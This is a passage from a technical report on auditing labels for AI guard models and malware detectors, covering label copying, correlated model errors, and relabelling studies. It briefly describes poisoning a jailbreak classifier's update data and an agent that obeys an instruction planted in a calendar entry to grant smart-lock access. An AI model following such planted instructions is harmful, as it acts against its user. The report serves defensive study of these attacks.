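- Opir's training set may include the same item, because it reuses part of WildGuard's data.
- WildGuard learns from the label, and its verdicts then help to select the jury for Aegis 2.0. That jury may make the same mistake on similar replies.
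- LR-Guard, when trained on either dataset, follows the stored label even if its teacher model recognises the harm.
- A developer who relabels the data as in DT-Guard keeps the label if the new model also considers the reply safe.

This path is a reconstruction, not an observed case. At most steps, no person would look at the reply again. A developer who later found the same label in several of these datasets might mistake one GPT-4 judgment for several independent ones.

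### Mistakes and differences in policy

A label is a mistake if careful annotators would change it when applying the dataset's own policy. Relabelling studies often also count label changes that result from differences in policy as corrections.

Qwen3Guard's test results show how much policy can matter. A user can treat its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe or as safe. The table gives the largest model's F1 scores on English prompts under each choice, with the same underlying verdicts in both columns.

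| Test set | "Controversial" treated as unsafe | "Controversial" treated as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 85.6 |

The stricter reading lowers scores by about 14 points on ToxicChat and raises them by about 15 on Aegis. Random labelling errors would not produce such large differences in opposite directions. The labels in the two test sets evidently follow different standards for what is unsafe, at least for the kinds of prompt they contain.

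The choice of reading also affects how guard models rank. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 over seven sets of English prompts, but this average uses whichever reading scores better on each set. If the same reading is used for every set, the average is 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. A company has to choose one policy for a given product, so the lower figures are a better guide to the performance it would get.

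A classifier's strictness depends on the proportion of safe to unsafe examples in its training data as well as on the individual labels. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples made its model pass some borderline test items it had previously flagged. Two developers could therefore train on equally accurate labels and get classifiers that disagree because their proportions of safe examples differ.

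Several datasets have a middle category for doubtful cases, but they define it differently. Annotators of Aegis 2.0 could choose "Needs Caution" when they found a conversation ambiguous. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" samples are mostly those on which a strict and a lenient classifier conflict. DT-Guard's "Borderline" samples are those on which one model gave different answers in repeated runs. That model might answer inconsistently on a difficult sample that has a clear answer, or consistently on a question that divides people. Merging the three categories would mix human doubt, differences in strictness and a model's inconsistency.

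Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed cases where GLiGuard disagreed with its test labels and found both mistakes and policy differences. A request to find a hit man was labelled "safe", which is hard to defend under any policy. A request for the driving licence number of the fictional character Frodo Baggins was labelled "unsafe". In OpenAI's test set, all the harmful prompts they examined that GLiGuard had missed were personal accounts of injury or self-harm. Whether a filter should flag these is a matter of policy.

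They concluded that GLiGuard's real false-alarm rate is lower than its scores suggest. The review does not establish this, because they looked only at cases that counted against the model. If GLiGuard passed a harmful prompt that was wrongly labeled "safe", its score would count that as correct. Estimating the real error rate would require reviewing a random sample of all items, including those where the model and the label agreed.

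### GuardZoo's new labels

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* addresses conflicting policies by relabelling data from nine sources under one list of 15 harm categories. The resulting dataset, GuardZoo, has 32,460 samples, about half of them from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard's data.

Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) classified every sample. If all three gave the same safety verdict and the same categories, that answer became the label. This determined the labels for 20,133 samples, or 62%. Human annotators decided the labels for the other 12,327.

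People decided only 38% of the labels in GuardZoo, which the paper calls a human-annotated benchmark. They reviewed only the samples on which the three models disagreed. This may be a good use of their time, since disputed samples probably need more attention, but the annotators never saw a sample if all three models made the same mistake on it. The 38% also overstates how often the models disagreed about safety, because a sample counted as disputed even when they disagreed only about its categories.

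The GuardZoo paper does not report how many of the original labels changed. That number would not be an error rate for the source datasets, because a label could change without having been wrong under its original policy. GuardZoo's categories include copyright violations and controversial political topics, which the original policy may not cover. To measure mistakes, annotators would have to relabel a sample of each source dataset under that dataset's own policy.

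The tests on GuardZoo still help show how much guard models depend on their labels. Before further training, eight guard models matched GuardZoo's safe and unsafe labels on between 45% and 77% of the test samples. After training on GuardZoo, all eight matched between 87% and 89%. The models differ greatly in size and origin, so their similar scores after training suggest that much of the earlier gap between them came from their training data rather than their ability. The training also exposed them to GuardZoo's kinds of conversation, so labelling policy is only part of the explanation.

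A second test used ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data, which the developers had relabelled in the same way but kept out of training. Four of the retrained guard models had F1 scores for unsafe samples of about 90 to 91 on sources used in training, but between 37 and 66 on these two. Conflicting source policies cannot easily explain this drop, because all the test labels came from the same procedure. Differences in the prompts themselves must account for much of it, though F1 also falls when unsafe samples are rarer. A shared policy would therefore probably not have removed the whole gap in the earlier LR-Guard results, in which each model did best on the dataset it was trained on.

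### Labels for reasoning and actions

A monitor may need to assess an AI system's actions or reasoning as well as its replies to the user. Each needs its own labels, because a model's reasoning can contain harmful details even when its reply is a harmless refusal.

To build the test set in *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 1,993 prompts to four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two had ordinary safety training, and the other two were versions altered to suppress refusals. Removing incomplete results left 5,000 combinations of prompt, reasoning and reply.

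Three other models then labelled each part as safe or unsafe and quoted the words that supported their verdict. The majority verdict became the label. A person reviewed it only if no model in the majority had quoted the text word for word. This check can catch invented evidence, but it does not test whether the quoted words justify the label. If two models gave the same wrong verdict and one of them quoted the text exactly, the wrong label would pass without review.

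Fourteen of the 18 guard models that Wu and colleagues tested did best on prompts. WildGuard's F1 score was 86.4 on prompts, 69.9 on replies and 59.6 on reasoning. The largest Qwen3Guard model showed the same pattern (88.4, 83.6 and 75.7), even though its training data included reasoning text. Scores may be lower on reasoning because guard models are worse at judging it, because its labels are less reliable, or both.

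The Qwen Team's own tests provide a useful comparison, because people labelled its test set of reasoning and replies. Several guard models appear in both studies, and the table shows five of them:

| Guard model | F1 on the Qwen Team's human-labelled set | F1 on reasoning in TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, smallest version | 83.1 or 83.6, depending on the reading | 71.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 72.0 | 63.1 |
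| WildGuard | 71.4 | 59.6 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 61.1 | 59.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 59.3 | 50.7 |

The five models in the table rank in the same order in both columns, which is some reassurance that TRACE's labels can show which guard models are better. PolyGuard is an exception. It scored below the smallest Qwen3Guard on the Qwen Team's set (81.1) but above it on TRACE (82.6), although the two studies tested different sizes of PolyGuard. The absolute scores are less certain than the order. All five models scored 2 to 12 points lower on TRACE, and the scores alone are not enough to tell whether TRACE has harder material, a different policy or more wrong labels.

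Labels for actions depend on context, as labels for conversations do. GuardZoo has 2,564 samples from three datasets about AI agents. In one sample, a user asks an agent for the details of a medical appointment. The calendar entry contains an instruction to give another person permanent access to a smart lock, and the agent follows it. The final label places this case in three categories. An annotator who saw only the last action might mistake it for a routine request, so a label for an agent's behaviour is of little use without a record of what the user asked and what the agent had read.

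### Errors that language models share

In all of these datasets, agreement between models counts as evidence that a label is right. The datasets differ in how closely related the models are and in when a person steps in.

| Dataset | Models that judge | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, replies | Two models from Mistral and one from Google | Before the vote; the models judge only replies from conversations that people called unsafe |
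| Qwen3Guard | Several Qwen models | For the hand-labelled part of the data |
| DT-Guard | One model, repeatedly | When three further runs all contradict the original label |
| GuardZoo | One model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | When the three models disagree |
| TRACE | One model each from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot | When no quotation from the winning side appears in the text |

In Aegis 2.0, the two Mistral models can outvote the third model. In DT-Guard, repeated runs can reveal uncertainty in GLM-5.1's labels, but they give little protection against a mistake the model makes every time. GuardZoo and TRACE take each vote from a different company's model, which should help, although models from different companies also share errors.

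*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on two public leaderboards and finds that they often choose the same wrong answer. The overlap is greater between related models and between more accurate ones. On one leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct relationship between the models. As with antivirus engines, a list of known business ties would not have included this pair.

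Those figures do not carry over directly to safety labels. On a question with four options, two models that are both wrong can still choose different answers, so their agreement is informative. If the only answers are "safe" and "unsafe", two models that are both wrong always agree, so a developer needs to know how often they are wrong about the same items.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the effective-votes formula, three models with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation hardly changed when the paper removed questions whose answers the models might have learned in training.

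The problem is probably smaller for safety labels than for forecasts, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, whereas a safety label does not depend on a future event. The forecasting result is still relevant to GuardZoo, which used newer and smaller models from the same three companies.

A majority vote can be wrong when models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so adding more models of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

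Developers may still have reason to use a panel instead of one model. The researchers could identify the best model only because they had an answer key, which most builders of safety datasets lack. A panel can also expose disagreements for people to resolve. But a panel is least useful for deciding that a sample needs no human review, which is what GuardZoo and DT-Guard mainly rely on it for.

### Labelling models that change

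A label from a language model or an online service also depends on when the developer obtained it. Rao and colleagues call commercial moderation services "non-static" because their owners can change them. They recorded the dated version of GPT-4 they used in their own experiments so others could identify it. If a developer records only the name of a service, nobody can tell later whether two batches of labels came from the same system.

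Readers can miss such changes when a paper reuses old test results. In 2026, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* listed F1 scores for OpenAI's moderation service of 37.8 on Aegis 2.0 and 12.1 on WildGuard. Ghosh and colleagues had published the same figures in January 2025. The later paper acknowledges that it adapted its comparison from earlier work, but a reader could easily think the figures describe the current service.

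Updating to a newer version can change the labels even when a developer knows which versions are involved. In the Qwen Team's tests, Llama Guard 4 scored lower than the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 on all seven sets of English prompts, averaging 75.9 compared with 79.4. The newer model may be less accurate on these prompts or may apply a different policy. Either way, a developer who trains a small classifier on Llama Guard's verdicts, as some have done, would get a different classifier from the newer version. Merging labels from both versions would create the same difficulty as merging VirusTotal's March and May flags on ClawHub.

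### Deliberately planted examples

Attackers may also manipulate the new examples that developers collect to update a classifier. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found in laboratory tests that poisoning 1% of the update data could make a jailbreak classifier block harmless prompts or pass harmful ones.

The relabelling procedures used for the datasets above mainly check whether each label fits its text, so they would probably miss correctly labelled examples that carry a backdoor, like those in the malware experiments.

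## How to audit labels taken from others

A team can run the first checks below on records and verdicts it already has. The later ones need expert reviewers or many retrained models, so it makes sense to use the results of the first checks to decide where to direct that effort.

### Record where every label came from

For each label, the team records the source, the version of the tool or model, the date of the verdict, and the person or account that submitted the item. It also keeps each source's own verdict, because nobody can recover the separate verdicts from an aggregated label. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the item changes, ties each verdict to the exact item the source examined.

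*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued jointly with other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends protecting the record itself with a signed database. People can add entries, but nobody can alter old ones unnoticed. Developers check the signature before each training run and abandon the run if the check fails.

Missing records limit what an audit can find. Zhu and colleagues could not explain about 15% of the changed verdicts in their year of rescans because the version data was missing. Xiong and Zhang lost access to two of their sources during their study, when the public repository of skill files went offline and ClawHub stopped supplying the text of users' comments. They could check the scanners against the original files only because they had saved a copy. A team should therefore store the items as well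 as links to them.

Provenance is most useful after someone finds a bad label, because the team can then pull every other label with the same source, version or submitter. AI 100-2 (NIST, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes a related technique called poison forensics, which starts from an attack on a working model and traces it back to the training examples responsible. Provenance does not show whether a label is right, and an attacker can submit items from many accounts, so a search by submitter may miss some of them.

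### Look for sources that share errors

The team then checks whether its sources are independent. It lists known ties, such as common owners, licensed engines, shared datasets, and models trained on another model's outputs. Verdict histories can reveal further ties, as they did for Microsoft, Cyren and McAfee. A rare mistake shared by several sources is stronger evidence of copying, and the dates of the verdicts can help narrow down which source it started with.

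Once the team has some reference labels, it can directly measure how much the sources' errors overlap. For each pair of sources, it compares the rate at which both are wrong about the same item with the product of their individual error rates, separately for malicious and benign items.

*AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ClarAVy and a similar tool, AVClass2, against malware family names from expert reports. Of the 7,243 Android files for which both tools named a family, both were wrong on 33.19% and just one was wrong on about 11%. If two tools with these error rates erred independently, both would be wrong on at most 15% of the files.

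The tools gave the same wrong name to 25.38% of the files. They agreed on about 81% of the files, so about 31% of the names they agreed on were wrong. The overlap is unsurprising because both tools read the same antivirus reports, but a builder would have gained little by using one to confirm the other.

If several sources make matching errors, the team can treat those sources as one vote, whether the errors come from copying or from a common cause. Checking for matching errors fails when every source makes the same mistake on an item for which the team has no reference label.

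### Use only labels that existed at the time

A detector can look better than it is if it trains on labels that were not available at the time being simulated. Suppose a malicious file appears in March with no flags and has 20 by October. If a researcher downloads the report in October and uses it to simulate a detector trained in April, the detector trains on a label that no developer had in April.

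Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, studied malware detection using 1.1 million programs that users submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. They retrained a detector every week and tested it on the next week's files. For the final labels, they used rescans from February and March 2015 and labeled a file malicious if at least four of 32 engines flagged it.

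| Labels used for training | Malware detected at 0.5% false alarms | Malware detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Only those available at the time | 72% | 76% |
| Final label, four weeks after a file appears | not given | 80% |
| Final label, one week after a file appears | not given | 84% |
| Final label at once, files in date order | 91% | 92% |
| Final label at once, files divided at random | 92% | 92% |

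Training on older files and testing on newer ones is a common precaution, but it removed only one of the 20 points of inflation at a 0.5% false alarm rate. The other 19 came from the labels. The rows for one and four weeks are upper limits on what frequent rescans could achieve, because some malware goes undetected for much longer.

A team therefore needs two labels for each item. It trains the model with the label available on the training date and scores the model with the latest one. Relabelling after a delay also improves the next training set. Among programs scanned several times, 29.6% gained at least five flags between the first and last scan, while only 0.25% lost at least five.

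The final labels in this study were antivirus verdicts, so the detection rates measure agreement with later antivirus verdicts. Miller and colleagues point out that this makes the engines look more accurate than they are, because an engine's false alarm makes the file more likely to be labeled malicious. They suggest excluding an engine's own verdicts from the labels used to evaluate it, but did not do so. The same precaution applies when auditing any label source.

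Waiting to use labels doesn't remove mistakes that nobody corrects. Labels from a newer language model aren't necessarily better either, so the team has to compare both versions' labels with reference labels before replacing the old ones.

### Retrain without each source

To see how much a source affects the model, the team rebuilds the aggregated labels without it, retrains, and compares the results. The team should repeat each training run several times, because scores vary between runs even when the labels are the same. It can save work by first counting how many labels would change, which requires no training.

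Bai and colleagues did something similar by replacing the label source instead of removing it. They trained two classifiers on family names from four sources and always tested them against the expert names:

| Source of training labels | Accuracy of the two classifiers |
|---|---|
| Expert reports | 97% and 97% |
| ClarAVy | 60% and 60% |
| AVClass2 | 54% and 56% |
| Kaspersky's engine alone | 44% and 44% |

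The source of the labels mattered far more than the choice of classifier, but part of the gap between sources comes from files that were grouped correctly but given the wrong family name. On a score that measures only whether files from the same family are grouped together, the classifiers trained on ClarAVy's labels reached 86% and 87%, compared with 97% for those trained on expert labels. A team that only needs to group related files would lose much less by using ClarAVy's labels than one that needs the correct family names.

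NIST describes a finer version of this check, called RONI, which leaves out any training example that lowers the model's accuracy. This suits attacks that damage the whole model, but a targeted attack can leave accuracy almost unchanged, so the team also has to compare the models' answers on important individual items.

Removing one source at a time can miss a group of copies, since the remaining copies still supply the same verdicts. The team should also remove each suspected group as a whole. Even that would have revealed little in the experiment with 13 antivirus engines, because the attacker could mislead all of them. If removing a source changes the model, that shows only that the source has influence, and the team needs reference labels to judge whether the influence is good.

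### Build reference labels

#### From expert reports

*MOTIF* and *AndroTruth* both took malware family names from published investigations. *MOTIF* reviewed thousands of reports that 14 security organisations published between 2016 and 2021. It kept only reports that were free to read, contained a detailed technical analysis, and linked each file's hash to a family. That left 644 reports and 4,369 files, of which 3,095 could be obtained in the required Windows format. *AndroTruth* has 8,172 Android files from 276 reports.

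Expert reports can conflict too. Kaspersky and IBM gave one Android file unrelated family names and described different behaviour. Bai and colleagues could not tell which name was right, so they discarded the file. Many of the reports also come from companies that make antivirus engines, so the labels are not wholly independent of those engines, although readers can check the evidence behind the labels.

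Majority voting was 62.10% accurate on *MOTIF*, but that figure covers only files for which a majority of engines agreed on a family. There was no majority for 1,198 of the 3,095 files. If those count as failures, voting gave the right name for only 38% of all files.

Companies tend to write reports about malware they find interesting. Malware from groups behind targeted attacks makes up nearly a third of *MOTIF*, while adware is rare. Reports also take time, and 28.34% of the files in *AndroTruth* first appeared in a report more than a year after reaching VirusTotal. Neither dataset contains harmless files, so a team needs another source of those to measure false alarms.

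#### From blind review

Developers of safety classifiers rarely have such reports and usually need people to review the items. In a blind double review, two people judge each item without seeing the existing label or each other's answer. In the next step, called adjudication, they discuss the items on which they differ, or a third person decides. Hiding the existing label matters because a reviewer who sees "safe" may look less hard for a problem.

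Xiong and Zhang's review of 180 skills is a useful model. Both reviewers followed a written codebook and gave a judgment, a risk level and their confidence. They could answer "insufficient evidence" instead of guessing, and the study kept their original answers after they resolved their disagreements. A codebook also helps separate mistakes from policy differences, because it states which policy the reviewers apply.

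A team with limited time should review a larger share of the items on which its sources disagree, since errors are more common there. It still needs a random sample of the items on which they agree, because that is where shared errors lie. To estimate the error rate of the whole dataset, it then weights each group by its real size:

estimated error rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the dataset) × (share of reviewed items in the group with a wrong label).

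Xiong and Zhang weighted their results in this way, but it made little difference because they had reviewed about 65% of both the flagged skills (80 of 122) and the unflagged ones (100 of 154). The worked example at the end of this section shows a larger effect.

The items should also come from the setting in which the classifier will work, because a test on a more convenient sample can miss failures even if its labels are perfect. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied detectors that judge programs by their behaviour. Such detectors catch about 95% of malware, with a 1% false alarm rate, when researchers train and test them on recordings from a sandbox, a controlled test computer. They caught only about 17% on recordings from customers' computers, where simpler tools had already removed the easy cases. Training on customers'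 recordings raised this to about 49%.

### How many labels to check

If a share *s* of labels is bad, the probability that a random sample of *n* items contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

In the poisoning experiment with 13 engines, about 100 bad files per target made up 0.06% of the training data. At that share, a random sample of 1,000 items has a 45% chance of containing at least one bad item, and raising the chance to 95% requires a sample of about 5,000.

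Reviewers also have to recognise a bad label when they see it. If they recognise only half of the bad labels, their chance of finding one among 1,000 items falls to 26%, and they need to check about 10,000 items for a 95% chance. Checking only the labels cannot reveal clean-label poisoning, however large the sample.

The time an audit takes depends on the material. If two people each spend one minute on every prompt, 5,000 prompts take about 167 person-hours. *MOTIF* cites an average of ten hours for a full analysis of one unfamiliar malware file. At that rate, 5,000 files would take 50,000 hours.

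If a random sample of 1,000 items contains no bad labels, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which is five times the share in that experiment. Random sampling works well for estimating ordinary label noise, but it is poor at ruling out a small attack.

Knowing who submitted each label can make the search for bad labels more efficient. Suppose 0.06% of all labels are bad, and they all come from new submitters, who supplied a tenth of the data. Then 0.6% of the new submitters' labels are bad, and checking about 500 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad label. However, the team has to choose the right tenth to check, and a careful attacker may avoid looking new.

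### Search for errors automatically

Confident learning, a method developed by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, uses a model's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong:

1. Divide the data into parts. Train a model on all but one part, predict the labels of that part, and repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, take the items that carry its label and average the model's confidence in that class. This average becomes the cut-off for the class.
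3. List every item for which the model's confidence in a different class reaches that class's cut-off.

Suppose the model's average confidence in "unsafe" is 0.8 for items labelled "unsafe". An item labelled "safe" then goes on the list if the model gives it a 0.85 probability of being unsafe, but not if the probability is 0.7. A separate cut-off for each class allows for a model that is generally less sure about one of them.

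Checking labels against a model's predictions works well for scattered errors. If one prompt in a group of 50 similar prompts has the wrong label, the model learns the right answer from the other 49, and its prediction disagrees with the wrong label. But if all 50 have the same wrong label, the model learns the error and its predictions match the labels. Planted examples often come in such groups, as do the mistakes that antivirus engines and language models share. Putting near-identical items in the same part of the data split should help, because the model then predicts each item's label without having trained on the other copies. It would not help if the sources mislabel everything of that kind.

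Patterned errors also do more damage than random ones, so an automated search is best at finding the less harmful errors. Bai and colleagues used the files that Kaspersky's engine had assigned to a malware family, and about 55% of those assignments were wrong. When they replaced the same share of expert labels with random wrong names, their two classifiers were still 81% and 90% accurate. When the wrong names followed Kaspersky's typical confusions, accuracy fell to 54% and 55%. With Kaspersky's actual labels, it was 45% for both.

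A model can also help by choosing what people review. When their detector gave a very high score to a file that no antivirus engine had flagged, Miller and colleagues relabelled the file as malicious. They sent the files with the next-highest scores to a reviewer. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, ten reviews a day raised detection from 72% to 77%, and 80 a day raised it to 89%. When the reviewer caught only 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files, 80 reviews a day still raised detection to 82%.

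The simulated reviewer gave the later antivirus verdicts as its answers, so real experts might do better or worse. The procedure doesn't recheck files that the engines have flagged, so it can find missed malware but would leave every copied false alarm in place. The reviewed files are also not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong overall.

### Limit what any example can do

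Certified defences mathematically guarantee that a small number of poisoned examples cannot change a particular prediction. NIST lists several, including Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote.

The guarantee follows from counting votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to one part, so an added example can affect only one model. Suppose 35 of 50 models vote "malicious" and 15 vote "benign". Nine added examples can change at most nine votes, so "malicious" still wins by at least 26 to 24. Ten could produce a tie. In general, *k* added examples cannot change the result if the winning side leads by more than 2*k* votes.

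Dividing the training files among many models and letting them vote could protect against attacks as small as the five false records that made detectors flag TikTok, but it is of little use against larger ones. To withstand the 6,000 poisoned files in the experiment by Severi and colleagues, the winning side would need a lead of more than 12,000 votes. That would require more than 12,000 models, and dividing 600,000 files among them would leave each with only about 50 to learn from.

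Even with 50 models, each sees only 2% of the data and will probably be less accurate, and every prediction requires running all 50. A guaranteed prediction can also still be wrong. If an antivirus engine mislabels thousands of files, the errors reach every part of the data, and the models may all agree on the wrong label. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested a similar defence with only five parts, so even a unanimous vote could guarantee protection against no more than two examples.

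Differential privacy also limits each example's influence, usually by adding random noise during training. NIST notes that this can lower accuracy. It also reports that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers, so their value for malware detectors and guard models is uncertain.

### What official texts ask for

NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and defences but sets no requirements. Its example of clean-label poisoning is malware detection with labels from antivirus engines. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against and suggests access controls, data cleaning, and records of provenance and integrity. It also lists the VirusTotal incident from the MITRE catalogue as a real poisoning attack, but cites no evidence beyond that catalogue.

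The joint guidance from NSA and its partners is more practical. Besides the signed record, it recommends auditing training data regularly, removing near-duplicates, and cleaning the data before every training run. It also advises developers to ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. It describes filtering out bad data at web scale as currently "a best-effort endeavor".

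Two of the guidance's recommendations need care when applied to labels. For data collected from the web, the guidance advises developers to rely on consensus, for example by trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. This makes an attack harder if the websites are independent, but copied captions would pass this check just as copied antivirus verdicts do. The guidance also says that gradual changes in a model's performance are likely due to changing data and abrupt ones to an attack. The targeted attacks on malware detectors hardly changed overall performance, so a team that watched only for abrupt changes would have missed them.

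Two articles of the EU AI Act impose legal duties that bear on training labels, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers of these systems must manage the origin of their data and how they label, clean, update and aggregate it. They must also consider their assumptions about what the data measures, and treating "undetected" as "benign" is one such assumption. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", so silver labels may be acceptable if a developer can justify them.

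Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a developer measures accuracy against unaudited labels, any errors in those labels would affect the stated figure.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Whether a safety classifier has to comply depends on the system it belongs to.

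None of these texts sets a sample size, an acceptable error rate or a test for whether label sources are independent, so a team has to decide these for itself.

### A worked audit

In a hypothetical example, a team has 100,000 prompts, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe" by a moderation service, a guard model and a language model. The team uses the majority label for training.

**Provenance.** The team's records show that the guard model's developers trained it on outputs from an earlier version of the language model, so the team suspects the two models share errors.

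Two reviewers judge 1,000 prompts blind, then resolve their disagreements. The team draws 600 of these prompts from the 20,000 on which the sources disagree.

| Group | Prompts in dataset | Reviewed | Majority label wrong | Estimated wrong labels in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sources agree | 80,000 | 400 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Moderation service disagrees with the other two | 13,400 | 402 | 132 | 4,400 |
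| Guard model disagrees with the other two | 3,300 | 99 | 9 | 300 |
| Language model disagrees with the other two | 3,300 | 99 | 9 | 300 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 158 | 6,600 |

The reviewers found wrong labels on 15.8% of the prompts they read, but the weighted estimate for the dataset is 6.6%, with a 95% interval of about 5.3% to 7.9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 80,000 undisputed prompts, where each error the reviewers found counts as 200 errors in the estimate.

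**Independence.** The guard model and the language model are each wrong on an estimated 9.3% of prompts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.9%. In the table, both are wrong on 6% (1,600 + 4,400 prompts), so their errors are correlated, as suspected. The moderation service is wrong more often, on 11.2%, but its errors overlap much less with the others'. A real audit would repeat this calculation separately for safe and unsafe prompts.

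Three months later, the team reruns the moderation service on the 1,000 reviewed prompts. The service changes 60 verdicts, of which 25 now match the reviewers' and 35 no longer do. The team keeps the old verdicts and records which version of the service produced them.

**Source removal.** The team retrains its classifier with different sources left out, counting ties as "safe". The classifier catches 52% of harmful requests framed as fiction with all three sources, 53% without the guard model, 52% without the language model, and 71% without either. Removing only one of these two models has little effect because the other still gives the same wrong verdicts.

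**Planted examples.** If an attacker had planted 60 examples on which all three sources agree, the review would have had only a 26% chance of including any of them. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have had a 45% chance, so focusing on disputed prompts made such an attack harder to find. The team also groups near-identical prompts by submitter. It finds 60 prompts containing the same odd phrase, all submitted by three accounts within two days. Their "safe" labels are correct, but nobody can explain the phrase, so the team leaves the prompts out of the training set.

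**Correction.** The team decides to have two people review each of the 13,400 prompts where the moderation service's label differs from all the others. At one minute per prompt for each reviewer, this takes about 447 hours. If the reviewers are always right, the review corrects about 4,400 labels and lowers the estimated error rate from 6.6% to 2.2%. Reviewing the same number of undisputed prompts would correct only about 268 labels. The team keeps the 1,000 prompts from the first review out of the training data to test the next version.
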